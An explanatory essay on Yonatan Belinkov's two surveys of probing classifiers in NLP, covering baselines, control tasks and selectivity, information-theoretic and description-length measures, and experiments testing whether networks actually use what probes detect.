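# Belinkov's surveys of probing classifiers

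## What probing classifiers are and how the two surveys describe them

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of a text, such as the part of speech of each word, from the internal activations of a larger neural network. If the probe predicts the property well, researchers usually conclude that the larger network has learned something about it. Probing spread through natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language, in the second half of the 2010s. Yonatan Belinkov reviewed the method twice. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2019) surveys the range of techniques for analysing language networks, starting with probing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) covers only probing and catalogues its problems.

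### Representations and a first example

A neural network for language turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the ones below. The network's representation of a word or sentence at a given layer is the vector it produces for it there. Training adjusts the network until its final output is right, and no engineer decides what the numbers in the representations stand for. Older NLP systems were easier to inspect, at least in theory, because people chose their inputs by hand (parts of speech, word classes, semantic relations) and could look up how much weight the system gave to each. Belinkov and Glass describe much of the analysis literature as trying to find out how neural networks capture these same concepts without being given them.

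Their worked example is an experiment from *Does string-based neural MT learn source syntax?* (Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight, 2016). Shi and colleagues trained two translation networks, one from English to French and one from English to German, on pairs of translated sentences without grammatical labels. They then froze the networks' weights and ran the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, over a corpus of syntactically annotated sentences. They recorded the encoder's hidden states and paired each vector with its syntactic label. Finally, they trained a logistic regression on these pairs, a classifier that multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability.

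The regression performed well enough that Shi and colleagues concluded that translation encoders learn a significant amount of syntax, about both single words and whole sentences. They also compared layers and found that the lower layer better preserved local features, while the upper layer tended to contain more global, abstract information. Belinkov and Glass think the method is most useful for comparisons like this, between models or between parts of one model.

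### Early probes, 2015 to 2018

Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 papers on word embeddings, which assign each word one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) took embeddings for seven languages and trained a linear classifier to predict each word's part of speech, gender, case, number and tense, along with facts about its place in the sentence's grammatical tree. The best of six embedding algorithms averaged about 82% across the tasks. Köhn chose a linear classifier partly because it shows how the vectors are arranged. Such a classifier computes one weighted sum per class and picks the class with the largest. If a class has the largest sum at two points in the vector space, the same is true everywhere on the straight line between them, because the difference between its sum and any other class's changes linearly along the line and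 is positive at both ends. Each class therefore occupies a single convex region, and high accuracy means that the vectors of nouns, for example, lie together in one such region.

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tested word vectors for facts about the world instead of grammar. They trained logistic regressions to predict entries in the database Freebase from the vectors of 260 country names and 1,645 city names, and tested them on places not used in training. For yes-or-no facts about countries, always guessing the more common answer gave 86% accuracy, the regressions gave 90%, and a ceiling model that received the database entries themselves as input gave 96%. The regressions failed to predict a country's numeric ISO code, as one would expect of an arbitrary number, but they could predict its telephone calling code. Calling codes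 follow geography (codes that start with 3 belong to southern and eastern Europe, codes that start with 4 to western and northern Europe), so a regression that picks up location needs little else to predict the code. A probe can thus succeed on a property that the vectors reflect only through something correlated with it.

Researchers then turned to vectors for whole sentences. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), which Belinkov co-wrote, Adi, Kermany and colleagues tested whether classifiers could use a sentence's vector to predict its length, whether it contains a given word, and which of two given words comes first. They compared vectors from a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, with a plain average of the sentence's word vectors. Classifiers predicted length with 82 to 87% accuracy from the recurrent network's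 vectors and 45 to 65% from the averages, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common length class. The averages contain information about length because word vectors scatter around zero, and averaging more of them produces a shorter vector.

A probe on the averaged vectors identified the earlier of two words 70% of the time, against 50% for chance, even though averaging discards word order. Adi and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of some English words to come before others, which a probe that receives both words can use to guess their order.

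Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, expanded the set to ten "probing tasks", with 100,000 training sentences for each. The tasks include predicting sentence length, the depth of the parse tree and the tense of the main verb, and detecting sentences in which two clauses have swapped places. They guarded against shortcuts more carefully than earlier researchers had. In the tense task, for instance, no target verb form appears in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe cannot simply learn a list of past-tense verbs.

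Two other groups arrived at much the same idea with different aims. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, wanted to know which procedure a network follows. They trained small recurrent networks to work out spelled-out sums such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )" and considered two possible procedures. The first finishes the inner bracket while holding ten in memory, and the second keeps a running total and adjusts it at every number. After the word "three", the current result is 8 under the first procedure and already 2 under the second. The hidden states should therefore contain different values depending on the procedure, and a "diagnostic classifier" trained on them can test which values are there. The evidence favoured something like the running total.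 This result is easier to interpret than a score for parts of speech because the property being probed comes from a hypothesis about the computation.

The word "probe" appears in work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and had it predict the same labels as the network. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points, and insisted that a probe must never influence the network it measures. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

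### How the 2019 survey ordered the field

By the end of 2018 there were enough such studies to need sorting, and probing was only one strand among them. Belinkov and Glass grouped the literature under these themes:

- linguistic information in networks, where probing belongs;
- visualisation, such as colour maps of activations;
- challenge sets, collections of test sentences that target one phenomenon, for example agreement between subject and verb;
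- adversarial examples, inputs altered as little as possible so that the network changes its answer;
- explanations of single predictions;
- a remainder that includes erasing parts of a network and asking people to spot the intruder in a group of words.

The surveys also discuss work from before deep learning. Around 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained recurrent networks on artificial sentences and found directions in their activations that tracked grammatical number, which is similar in aim to probing.

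They categorized studies of linguistic information by the method used, the property investigated, and the network component examined. The most common method, they write, was predicting properties from activations, which went by several names, including Adi and colleagues' "auxiliary prediction tasks". Other methods included correlating activations directly with a property, such as a word's depth in the parse tree, and counting how often a network's attention weights (the numbers that set how much each word draws on the others) agree with a linguistic relation. The properties ranged from sentence length to semantics and, in speech models, to accent and speaker. The components included word embeddings, hidden states, sentence embeddings and attention weights. Convolutional networks for text had received much less study.

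The survey's text cites only a sample of the studies. Belinkov and Glass (2019) put the full classification on a companion website titled *Analysis Methods in Neural NLP*. Its first table sorts the studies of linguistic information by the same three questions. The second sorts challenge sets by task, phenomenon, language, size and method of construction. The third sorts adversarial examples by what the attacker knows, whether the attack aims at a particular wrong answer, which unit of text it changes and which task it targets. Belinkov and Glass invite readers to add what is missing.

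From this material Belinkov and Glass drew a cautious picture. Networks learn a substantial amount about language, they do better on frequent properties than on rare ones, and several studies agree that lower and higher layers hold different kinds of information. Then they listed five gaps:

1. Probing had become standard practice without a theoretical foundation, and without good evidence on how the probe's task relates to the network's own task.
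2. Researchers often judged analysis methods by a few examples, above all in visualisation.
3. Little work explained individual predictions.
4. Most work concerned English.
5. Few challenge sets existed outside translation and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

The first gap, the lack of both a theory and an empirical link, matters most for later work. Without a theory, nobody could say what quantity a probe's accuracy estimates, or how to choose a probe that estimates it well. Without the empirical link, nobody could rule out that a network represents tense perfectly but doesn't use it when translating. Belinkov and Glass raised that possibility themselves. They did not propose a theory, which would have been out of place in such a broad survey.

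### The 2022 article's notation

Belinkov began the second review by defining the parts of a probing experiment. The original model f maps an input x to an output y, and its developers train it on an original dataset D_O of pairs (x, y). At layer l, the model produces the representation f_l(x). The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z, and the experimenter trains and tests it on a probing dataset D_P of pairs (x, z). In the translation experiment of Shi and colleagues, the symbols have the following meanings.

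| Symbol | Name | In the English–French experiment |
|---|---|---|
| f | original model | the translation network |
| D_O | original dataset | English sentences with French translations |
| PERF(f, D_O) | performance on the original task | how well the network translates |
| f_l(x) | representation at layer l | the encoder's hidden states |
| z | property | a syntactic label |
| D_P | probing dataset | English sentences with syntactic labels |
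| g | probing classifier | the logistic regression |
| PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) | probing performance | the regression's accuracy |

The last row matters most to the argument. A paper that reports 90% accuracy usually presents the figure as a finding about f, but the figure depends on four things.

A linear probe g may miss a property that a more complex probe would find, but a complex probe may learn the task from its own training labels while relying little on the representations from f.

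The probing dataset also affects the score. Averaged word vectors contain no information about word order, so the 70% score on word order came largely from regularities in English sentences. Conneau and colleagues' tense task has a similar problem despite their precautions. In 95.2% of its test sentences, the tense of the main verb is also the most frequent tense in the sentence, so they found that averaged word vectors do very well on the task without encoding which verb is the main one. A high score on this task need not mean that f encodes the structure of the clause.

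Belinkov points out that well-known models tend to differ in their training data, D_O, as well as in their design, so either could explain why one model gets a higher probing score than another. For this reason, some researchers had limited their conclusions to the particular trained models they examined. To separate the two effects, researchers could train different architectures on the same data, or one architecture on different data, but Belinkov found few studies that did either. One, by Zhang and colleagues (2021), found that models need less data to encode syntactic and semantic properties than to encode commonsense knowledge.

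Probing scores still have some value. When Shi and colleagues compared two layers of one network, they used the same kind of probe and the same annotated sentences. This held D_O and D_P fixed, so neither dataset alone can account for the difference they saw. It remains open whether the layers would rank the same way under a different g.

### Information, quality and extractability

One could try to use information theory to give the score a meaning that does not depend on the details. The mutual information between two quantities is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Belinkov writes the mutual information between a property z and a representation h as I(z; h), and describes training a probe as a way to estimate it.

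Alain and Bengio noted that each layer computes its output from the layer before, so by the data processing inequality, a later layer cannot contain more information about the image than an earlier one. Their probes still did better in deeper layers, because a linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information rather than how much there is. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the picture.

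"The representation contains z" and "a probe can easily get z out of the representation" are separate claims, but much of the literature had not distinguished them. Belinkov complains that researchers cited good probing scores as evidence of the "quality" of a representation, or of how "readable" or "extractable" a property was, without defining any of these words. For example, Conneau and colleagues take a successful tense classifier to mean that the encoder stores "readable tense information". Adi and colleagues assume that a property no classifier can predict is not encoded, then correct this in a parenthesis to say that it is not encoded in a useful way. Belinkov and Glass themselves had written that a probe's performance serves to evaluate the quality of the representations "and by proxy that of the original model".

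The terms "readable", "extractable" and "quality" are all imprecise, but not equally so. The first two can be made precise by specifying the kind of probe and how much effort it may use. "Quality" is harder to define precisely, because a representation might be excellent for translation exactly because it discards a verb tense that the translation doesn't need. Belinkov similarly concludes that absolute claims about quality look difficult to support, but that better measures make it possible to make relative claims and claims about how extractable a property is.

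### Standing and versions of the article

The 2022 article takes up pages 207 to 219 of *Computational Linguistics*, including references. Belinkov calls it a "squib", linguists' term for a brief piece that makes a point without everything a full paper would include. It reports no new experiments, so its argument depends on the studies it cites. Belinkov wrote or co-wrote several of the studies it criticises, including some of those quoted to illustrate the loose use of "quality" and related words, and also co-wrote one of the proposed corrections. The criticism is therefore hard to attribute to hostility or unfamiliarity with the method.

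After the notation and a short history, the article discusses five problems: what to compare a score with, which probe to use, the gap between correlation and causation, the gap between datasets and tasks, and the need to choose the property in advance. The last is a problem because a probe can only find properties that someone has thought to look for and annotated. In practice, the annotations often cover English text and use the traditional categories of grammar. Belinkov knew of only one attempt to avoid this limit, by Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), who had a model learn its own clusters of representations. Some clusters matched known categories, such as whether a word refers to a person, and others matched nothing in the usual annotation schemes.

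The first preprint, from February 2021, was titled *Probing Classifiers: Promises, Shortcomings, and Alternatives*. The final title replaces "Alternatives" with "Advances", and the text changed to match. The preprint discussed at some length several studies that alter neurons or inputs directly without training a probe. The final version moves these to a footnote as out of scope and keeps the interventions that use a probe. It also makes a smaller correction. The preprint said that training a probe "maximises" the mutual information between representation and property, which cannot be right because f is frozen, so that quantity is fixed before the probe's training begins. The final version says "estimating" instead. Its closing pages are also longer and give specific advice on how to design a probing experiment, where the preprint made a general recommendation to keep the method's complexity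 in mind.

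## What to compare a probe's score with, and how powerful the probe should be

Belinkov begins the discussion of problems by asking whether a hypothetical probing performance of 87.8 is high or low. If 85% of the words in the test set share one label, a probe that ignores the representations and always guesses that label scores 85, so 87.8 shows little. The same score would look far better if the labels were 45 parts of speech, none of them very common.

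### Baselines and skylines

Researchers therefore report a low reference score, or baseline, and sometimes a high one, which Belinkov calls a skyline. The simplest baseline is the score for always guessing the majority class. A stricter one comes from training the same probe on static word embeddings, which are the same for a word in every sentence. The difference between the two probes' scores estimates how much the network adds by using context. Conneau and colleagues used an estimate of human performance on their tasks as a skyline. Other researchers quote the best published result, or train a dedicated model to predict the property directly from the text instead of from frozen representations.

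The most demanding baseline is a copy of the network with random weights. Such a copy has learned nothing, but it still gives different words different vectors, and a probe with enough labelled examples can learn which vectors go with nouns. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this baseline into a significance test. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict emotions.) The test trains one probe on the real network and one on each of B copies with fresh random weights. The p-value is

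p = (1 + number of copies whose probe scores at least as high) / (B + 1),

so with 100 copies it cannot fall below 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies the test to BERT, a Google language model that many probing studies examine. On the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. A thousand sentences is a small sample, so this result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. On parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the copies, and the effect sizes shrank substantially. The paper also warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, because the comparison measures only what the trained layers add, and much of that information is already in the input word vectors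 and survives a pass through random layers.

In a third experiment, the probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and the random copies keep the trained word embeddings. The probe explains about 45% of the variance in the coordinates from the embeddings alone, 38% after the randomised layers, and slightly more after the trained layers than from the embeddings. A researcher who compared the last layer only with guessing would credit the whole network with geographic information that is mostly in the word embeddings.

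### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, leave the network alone and randomise the labels. To build a control task for part-of-speech tagging, they take each distinct word in the vocabulary and draw one of the 45 tags for it at random, with the frequencies that the tags have in the corpus. Every occurrence of the word then gets that tag, whatever the sentence. "Dog" might become a preposition throughout. A probe can do well on such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and it can do no better than chance on words missing from its training data. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies. In Belinkov's notation, with D_P,Rand for the probing dataset with random labels:

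SEL = PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) − PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P,Rand)

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers above a layer of context-free word vectors. The table gives their part-of-speech results. The control accuracies for layer 2 and the untrained network are calculated from the other two columns.

| Probe | Representation | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
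|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained recurrent layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On layer 1, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones, so the larger probe's small advantage may come from its capacity to memorise. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the usual way to restrain a probe, but it did not help (selectivity fell to 4.1). Cutting the hidden layer to ten units did. A linear probe is not always sufficient, though. In finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words) reached 89.0% accuracy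 with a selectivity of 6.6, and a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% with −0.7. (The paper's text gives the bilinear probe's selectivity as 16.7, which its results table lists for a version with dropout.) Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about syntax.

Selectivity also reverses the ranking of ELMo's layers. A probe on layer 1 tags parts of speech 0.6 points more accurately than a probe on layer 2, but the layer 2 probe's selectivity is 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that because layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, a probe on it can identify the word and guess its tag from that, while a probe on layer 2 has to rely more on information the network has extracted from context. Layer 2 and the untrained network also differ much more in selectivity than in accuracy.

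But the reversal comes entirely from the control column, where accuracy drops by 6.0 points from layer 1 to layer 2. This shows that word identity is harder to read from layer 2, but doesn't show that parts of speech are better represented there. The reversal also doesn't hold for every task. On grammatical dependencies, the bilinear probe is slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7, compared with 6.2 on layer 2).

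Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, raise a related objection, that accuracy on a control task depends on the network as well as the probe. They trained probes on a part-of-speech control task for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and for a copy with random weights. Control accuracy was lower for the random copy, falling from 69.6% to 45.7% with a multilayer probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% with logistic regression. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers depends on this effect, which fits poorly with their statement that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". A difference in selectivity between two networks may therefore come from how easily a probe can identify words from their vectors.

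Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences. A sentence rarely occurs twice, so if each sentence were given a fixed random label, the probe could rarely reuse a label it had memorised.

### The argument for the most powerful probe

Control tasks tend to favour weak probes, and many researchers already preferred linear ones. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. They hold that a probe should estimate the mutual information between property and representation as closely as possible, and they write it as a difference:

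I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

H(z) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. Nobody can compute H(z | h) exactly, because that would require the true probability of every label given every vector. But a probe's expected cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label, is an upper bound on H(z | h). Subtracting this cross-entropy from H(z) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, a researcher should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity itself. They argue that the ideal model for a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

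Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend it by rearranging the same equations:

cross-entropy = H(z) − I(z; h) + KL

The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities. Cross-entropy can be low because the representation contains much information or because the probe has learned the task well, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

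Pimentel and colleagues' definition has a stranger consequence. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so by the data processing inequality they cannot contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. They cannot contain less either, as long as no two sentences get the same vectors. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, because an exact coincidence among real-valued vectors has practically zero probability. One could then, in principle, recover the sentence from the vectors, and so

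I(z; sentence) = I(z; BERT(sentence)).

The same equation holds for any other network that gives different sentences different representations, including one with random weights. The representations from all these networks therefore contain the same amount of information about parts of speech. That amount depends on the language, since it measures how far a sentence determines the parts of speech of its words. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves. They urge researchers to define how easy a property is to extract, but don't attempt a definition.

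### Control functions

To give their estimates a reference point, Pimentel and colleagues introduce control functions, which alter the representation where a control task alters the labels. For a control function c, the information gain is

G = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h)).

In their experiments, c replaces BERT's vector for a word in context with a vector for the word alone, so the gain measures what context contributes. They tested a multilingual BERT on eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. With static fastText embeddings as the control, the gain for parts of speech was positive in only five languages and always below 9% of H(z), and in Turkish it was −4.2%. A negative gain is impossible in theory, because applying a function cannot add information, but probes with limited training data extracted less from BERT's vectors than from fastText's. So even these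 powerful probes did not measure the gain as defined, and their results already depended partly on ease of extraction. For the type of grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, the gain was positive in every language but never much above 12%.

Zhu and Rudzicz find that information gain and selectivity are nearly equivalent. When the two are used to estimate I(z; h), their errors differ only by terms that depend on the label distribution and the randomisation. The derivation assumes that selectivity is measured in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, that the probe fits the real task equally well in both set-ups, and that the randomisation is perfect, meaning that control labels are independent of the representations and control representations are independent of the true labels.

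That last condition is hard to meet. A linear probe recovers 71% of Hewitt and Liang's control labels from ELMo, so the labels are not independent of the representations, and fastText vectors are a useful control precisely because they predict parts of speech.

The experimental evidence that selectivity and information gain are almost equivalent is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked over 10,000 probe settings by selectivity, measured in accuracy, and by information gain, measured in cross-entropy. The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.14 for Spanish and 0.09 for French, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They call this strong agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlate no better (0.06 to 0.18). Belinkov overstates this evidence by reporting that the two criteria are almost equivalent "both theoretically and empirically".

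### Measuring ease of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure that counts the effort behind a score as well as the score. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the representations, while only the sender has the labels. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit them. Their online code works as follows:

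1. The two agree on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure, and split the dataset into blocks.
2. The sender transmits the first block without a model, at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels.
3. Both train a probe on the labels sent so far. Because they have agreed on everything in advance, they get the same probe.
4. The sender encodes the next block with this probe. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
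5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label, and add up the bits.

An invented example shows what this adds to accuracy. Suppose a probe predicts one of four labels for each of 80 words, using either representation A or representation B. Suppose also that within each block the probe gives every correct label the same probability.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | A: probability | A: bits | B: probability | B: bits |
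|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | nothing | 0.25 | 20 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 11–20 | 10 labels | 0.50 | 10 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 21–40 | 20 labels | 0.71 | 10 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 41–80 | 40 labels | 0.87 | 8 | 0.87 | 8 |
| Total | | | 48 | | 68 |

The probes do equally well once they have seen 40 labels, so their final scores would not distinguish A from B. The codelength is shorter for A because the probe needed fewer examples to learn the task from it. Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights and so gives small probes an advantage. The two codes gave similar results.

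They applied both to Hewitt and Liang's data, using a two-hidden-layer probe with very low selectivity. On ELMo's layer 1, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the control tags, but the online codelengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. In a separate comparison of ELMo with a partly randomised version, the accuracies were 97.8% and 95.7%, and the codelengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two layers, but their codelengths remained clearly different.

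Codelength ranks layer 1 above layer 2 (96 kilobits against 115), while selectivity ranks layer 2 higher. The rankings conflict because Voita and Titov compare the layers on the real task alone. If one instead takes the difference between the control and real codelengths, as Hewitt and Liang do with accuracies, layer 2 leads by 602 kilobits to 419. Unlike codelength on the real task, selectivity rewards a layer for making words hard to identify, and neither result shows whether a layer should get that credit.

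MDL still depends on the probe, the model and both datasets, as accuracy does. It also grows with the size of the probing dataset, so codelengths can be compared only when computed on the same data. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that the result depends on a prior (an assumption made in advance about which probe weights are likely), and that a researcher can choose a prior to favour some probes.

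They prefer to report accuracy and complexity separately. For each representation, they train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity. The probes that no other probe beats on both counts form the representation's Pareto frontier, and one representation is clearly better than another if its frontier is higher throughout. The area under the frontier, or hypervolume, summarises it in one number, but they advise publishing this number only with the curve. For linear probes, one of their complexity measures is the nuclear norm of the weight matrix, the sum of its singular values. For probes of any type, they measure how well the probe memorises training data with shuffled labels.

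The curves show why neither the simplest nor the most complex probes are enough. With the most complex probes, probing becomes an ordinary contest to build the best tagger. With the simplest, BERT scores lower than one-hot vectors, which identify each word with a single 1, because these probes can use little beyond the word's identity. Pimentel and colleagues partly blame the tasks. BERT and static embeddings scored about the same on part-of-speech tagging, but differed widely on full dependency parsing, in which the probe must build the whole grammatical tree.

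Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), two members of that group, later revised both this diagnosis and the argument from data processing in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They measure how much a representation helps a learner who has seen only N labelled examples. This measure, Bayesian mutual information, is the learner's cross-entropy without the representation minus its cross-entropy with it. It starts at zero and approaches ordinary mutual information as N grows, provided the learner's model can express the true probabilities. The data processing inequality does not apply to it for finite N, so a network can make information more usable by processing a sentence.

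Under this measure, representations that contain the same information in the limit can differ in how much data a probe needs to extract it. With few examples, the probe overfitted to BERT's vectors and predicted grammatical relations worse than it would have without them, while fastText's vectors improved predictions from the start. When data were scarce, the representations differed even on part-of-speech tagging, so Pimentel and Cotterell withdrew the claim that probing needs harder tasks. A claim that one representation makes a property easier to extract than another therefore needs to specify the amount of training data as well as the type of probe.

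### Probes with few or no trained parameters

Methods that need no training also avoid the question of what the probe learns. Belinkov describes studies that take a score for each pair of words from the network, such as an attention weight or the distance between their vectors, and use a standard algorithm to build the grammatical tree with the best total score. These methods belong at the low end of the complexity axis, although the algorithm is itself somewhat complex.

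Li and colleagues come close to this with prompting. They present the task as text and have GPT-2 predict the label with its weights frozen, though they train a prefix of up to 200 artificial tokens. Prompting reached 94.3% accuracy on parts of speech, about the same as a multilayer probe. On a GPT-2 with random weights, prompting reached only 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% for guessing the most common tag, while the multilayer probe reached 47.9%. By this comparison, prompting learns the least on its own. Yet on the control task it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, 19.8 against 24.4 for the multilayer probe and 40.8 for logistic regression. Li and colleagues trust the random-network comparison more, but a researcher who used only the control task would choose logistic regression over prompting.

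## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even a well-controlled probing score doesn't show whether the network uses the property. Belinkov attributes this to the fact that researchers freeze the original model f before they train the probe g on its representations at layer l. The score therefore doesn't depend on f's output, and it would stay the same if someone deleted every layer above l. It measures a correlation between a representation and a property, and a better probe only measures that correlation more accurately.

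### An example from translation

Belinkov and Glass illustrate the problem with an experiment from *Investigating 'Aspect' in NMT and SMT* (Vanmassenhove, Du and Way, 2017). The English sentence "He made dinner" doesn't show whether the speaker means a completed event or one in progress. French has a separate past tense for each, so a French translation has to use one or the other. Vanmassenhove's team labelled short English subtitles with the tense of their French reference translations and trained a logistic regression to predict that tense from the encoder's vectors. The regression was right for 90.95% of 2,000 test sentences, against 64.55% for always guessing the more common tense. The network's translations had the right tense only 79.05% of the time.

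Vanmassenhove concludes that the decoder, which writes the French sentence, loses some of the information, probably because it must also choose and order words, while the regression performs only one task. Belinkov and Glass mention two other findings relevant to the gap. Cífka and Bojar (2018) found that systems with better translations tended to have worse probing scores, so good translation may not require a network to capture every aspect of meaning. Artetxe and colleagues (2018) found that a linear transformation of word embeddings brings out information obscured in the original vectors. If the same is true of translation systems, the information is present but in a form that is hard to use.

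The error counts in Vanmassenhove's paper suggest a more mundane explanation. The network confused the two tenses in 143 sentences, or 7%, which is below the regression's 9% error rate. The other 276 or so translations marked wrong must have contained neither tense, or a verb form that the automatic evaluation did not recognise. Among translations with one of the two tenses, about 92% had the right one. Those sentences may have been easier than the rest, but the comparison is weak evidence that the decoder fails to use the tense information in the encoder's output.

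Belinkov cites a study by Lovering and colleagues (2021) in which the model's predictions tended to follow properties with a shorter description length. Ease of extraction may therefore be some evidence that a model uses a property, though it cannot establish that it does.

### Training a model that has no use for the property

A more direct test is to train a network on data in which the property cannot help with the task, and then probe for that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) did this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or neither. From the 392,702 training pairs of MultiNLI, a standard dataset for the task, they kept only those in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense, so that tense could not distinguish one answer from another. They built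 two similar control datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on random samples of MultiNLI of the same size.

The table gives probing accuracy for a recurrent encoder that averages its hidden states. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Training pairs | Ordinary data | Control data | Ordinary data, random initial embeddings | Control data, random initial embeddings |
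|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 69,652 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 102,452 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 43,178 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Ravichander and colleagues tested four encoders with pretrained word embeddings, and switching to control data lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Much of the information evidently came from the embeddings, since accuracy fell sharply when the networks started from random ones. Even then, accuracy stayed above chance and was about the same whether or not the property could help with the task.

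The control was imperfect. The rules that selected the sentences agree with the original probing labels only 88 to 89% of the time, so some sentences with the wrong tense or number probably got in. Holding the main verb's tense constant also lets the other verbs in a sentence vary, and a network might benefit from tracking those.

A synthetic experiment by Ravichander and colleagues avoids both problems. The inputs are strings of the letters a and b, and a premise entails a hypothesis if both start with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random place in a random half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. As they shrank the encoder, accuracy on the main task held steady while the probe's accuracy fell, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

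These results mean that a high probing score is not enough to show that the network needed the property for its task. A network trained on ordinary data may well use tense, but its probing score would look the same if it did not.

### Steering a network with its probe

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its representations and see how the output changes. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) did this with subject-verb agreement in a recurrent language model. After a singular subject, the model should give "suggests" a higher probability than "suggest", even when other words come between subject and verb. The researchers trained probes to predict the verb's number from the model's internal states. When the model got a sentence wrong, the probes often did badly from the subject onwards, before any distracting noun had appeared.

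They therefore intervened at the subject:

1. They paused the model once it had read the subject.
2. They applied the probe to its current state h and computed the error E between the probe's prediction and the correct number.
3. They moved the state a small step in the direction that reduces the error, h' = h − η∇E, where ∇E is the gradient of E with respect to h and η = 0.5.
4. They let the model read the rest of the sentence from the new state.

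The model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense. In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model at first rated "suggest" slightly more likely than "suggests", and afterwards rated "suggests" clearly more likely. Belinkov and Glass object that the study did not report the effect on the model's overall quality, for instance by measuring perplexity (how badly a model predicts text), but Giulianelli and colleagues did compare perplexity on a small set of sentences and found no strong differences.

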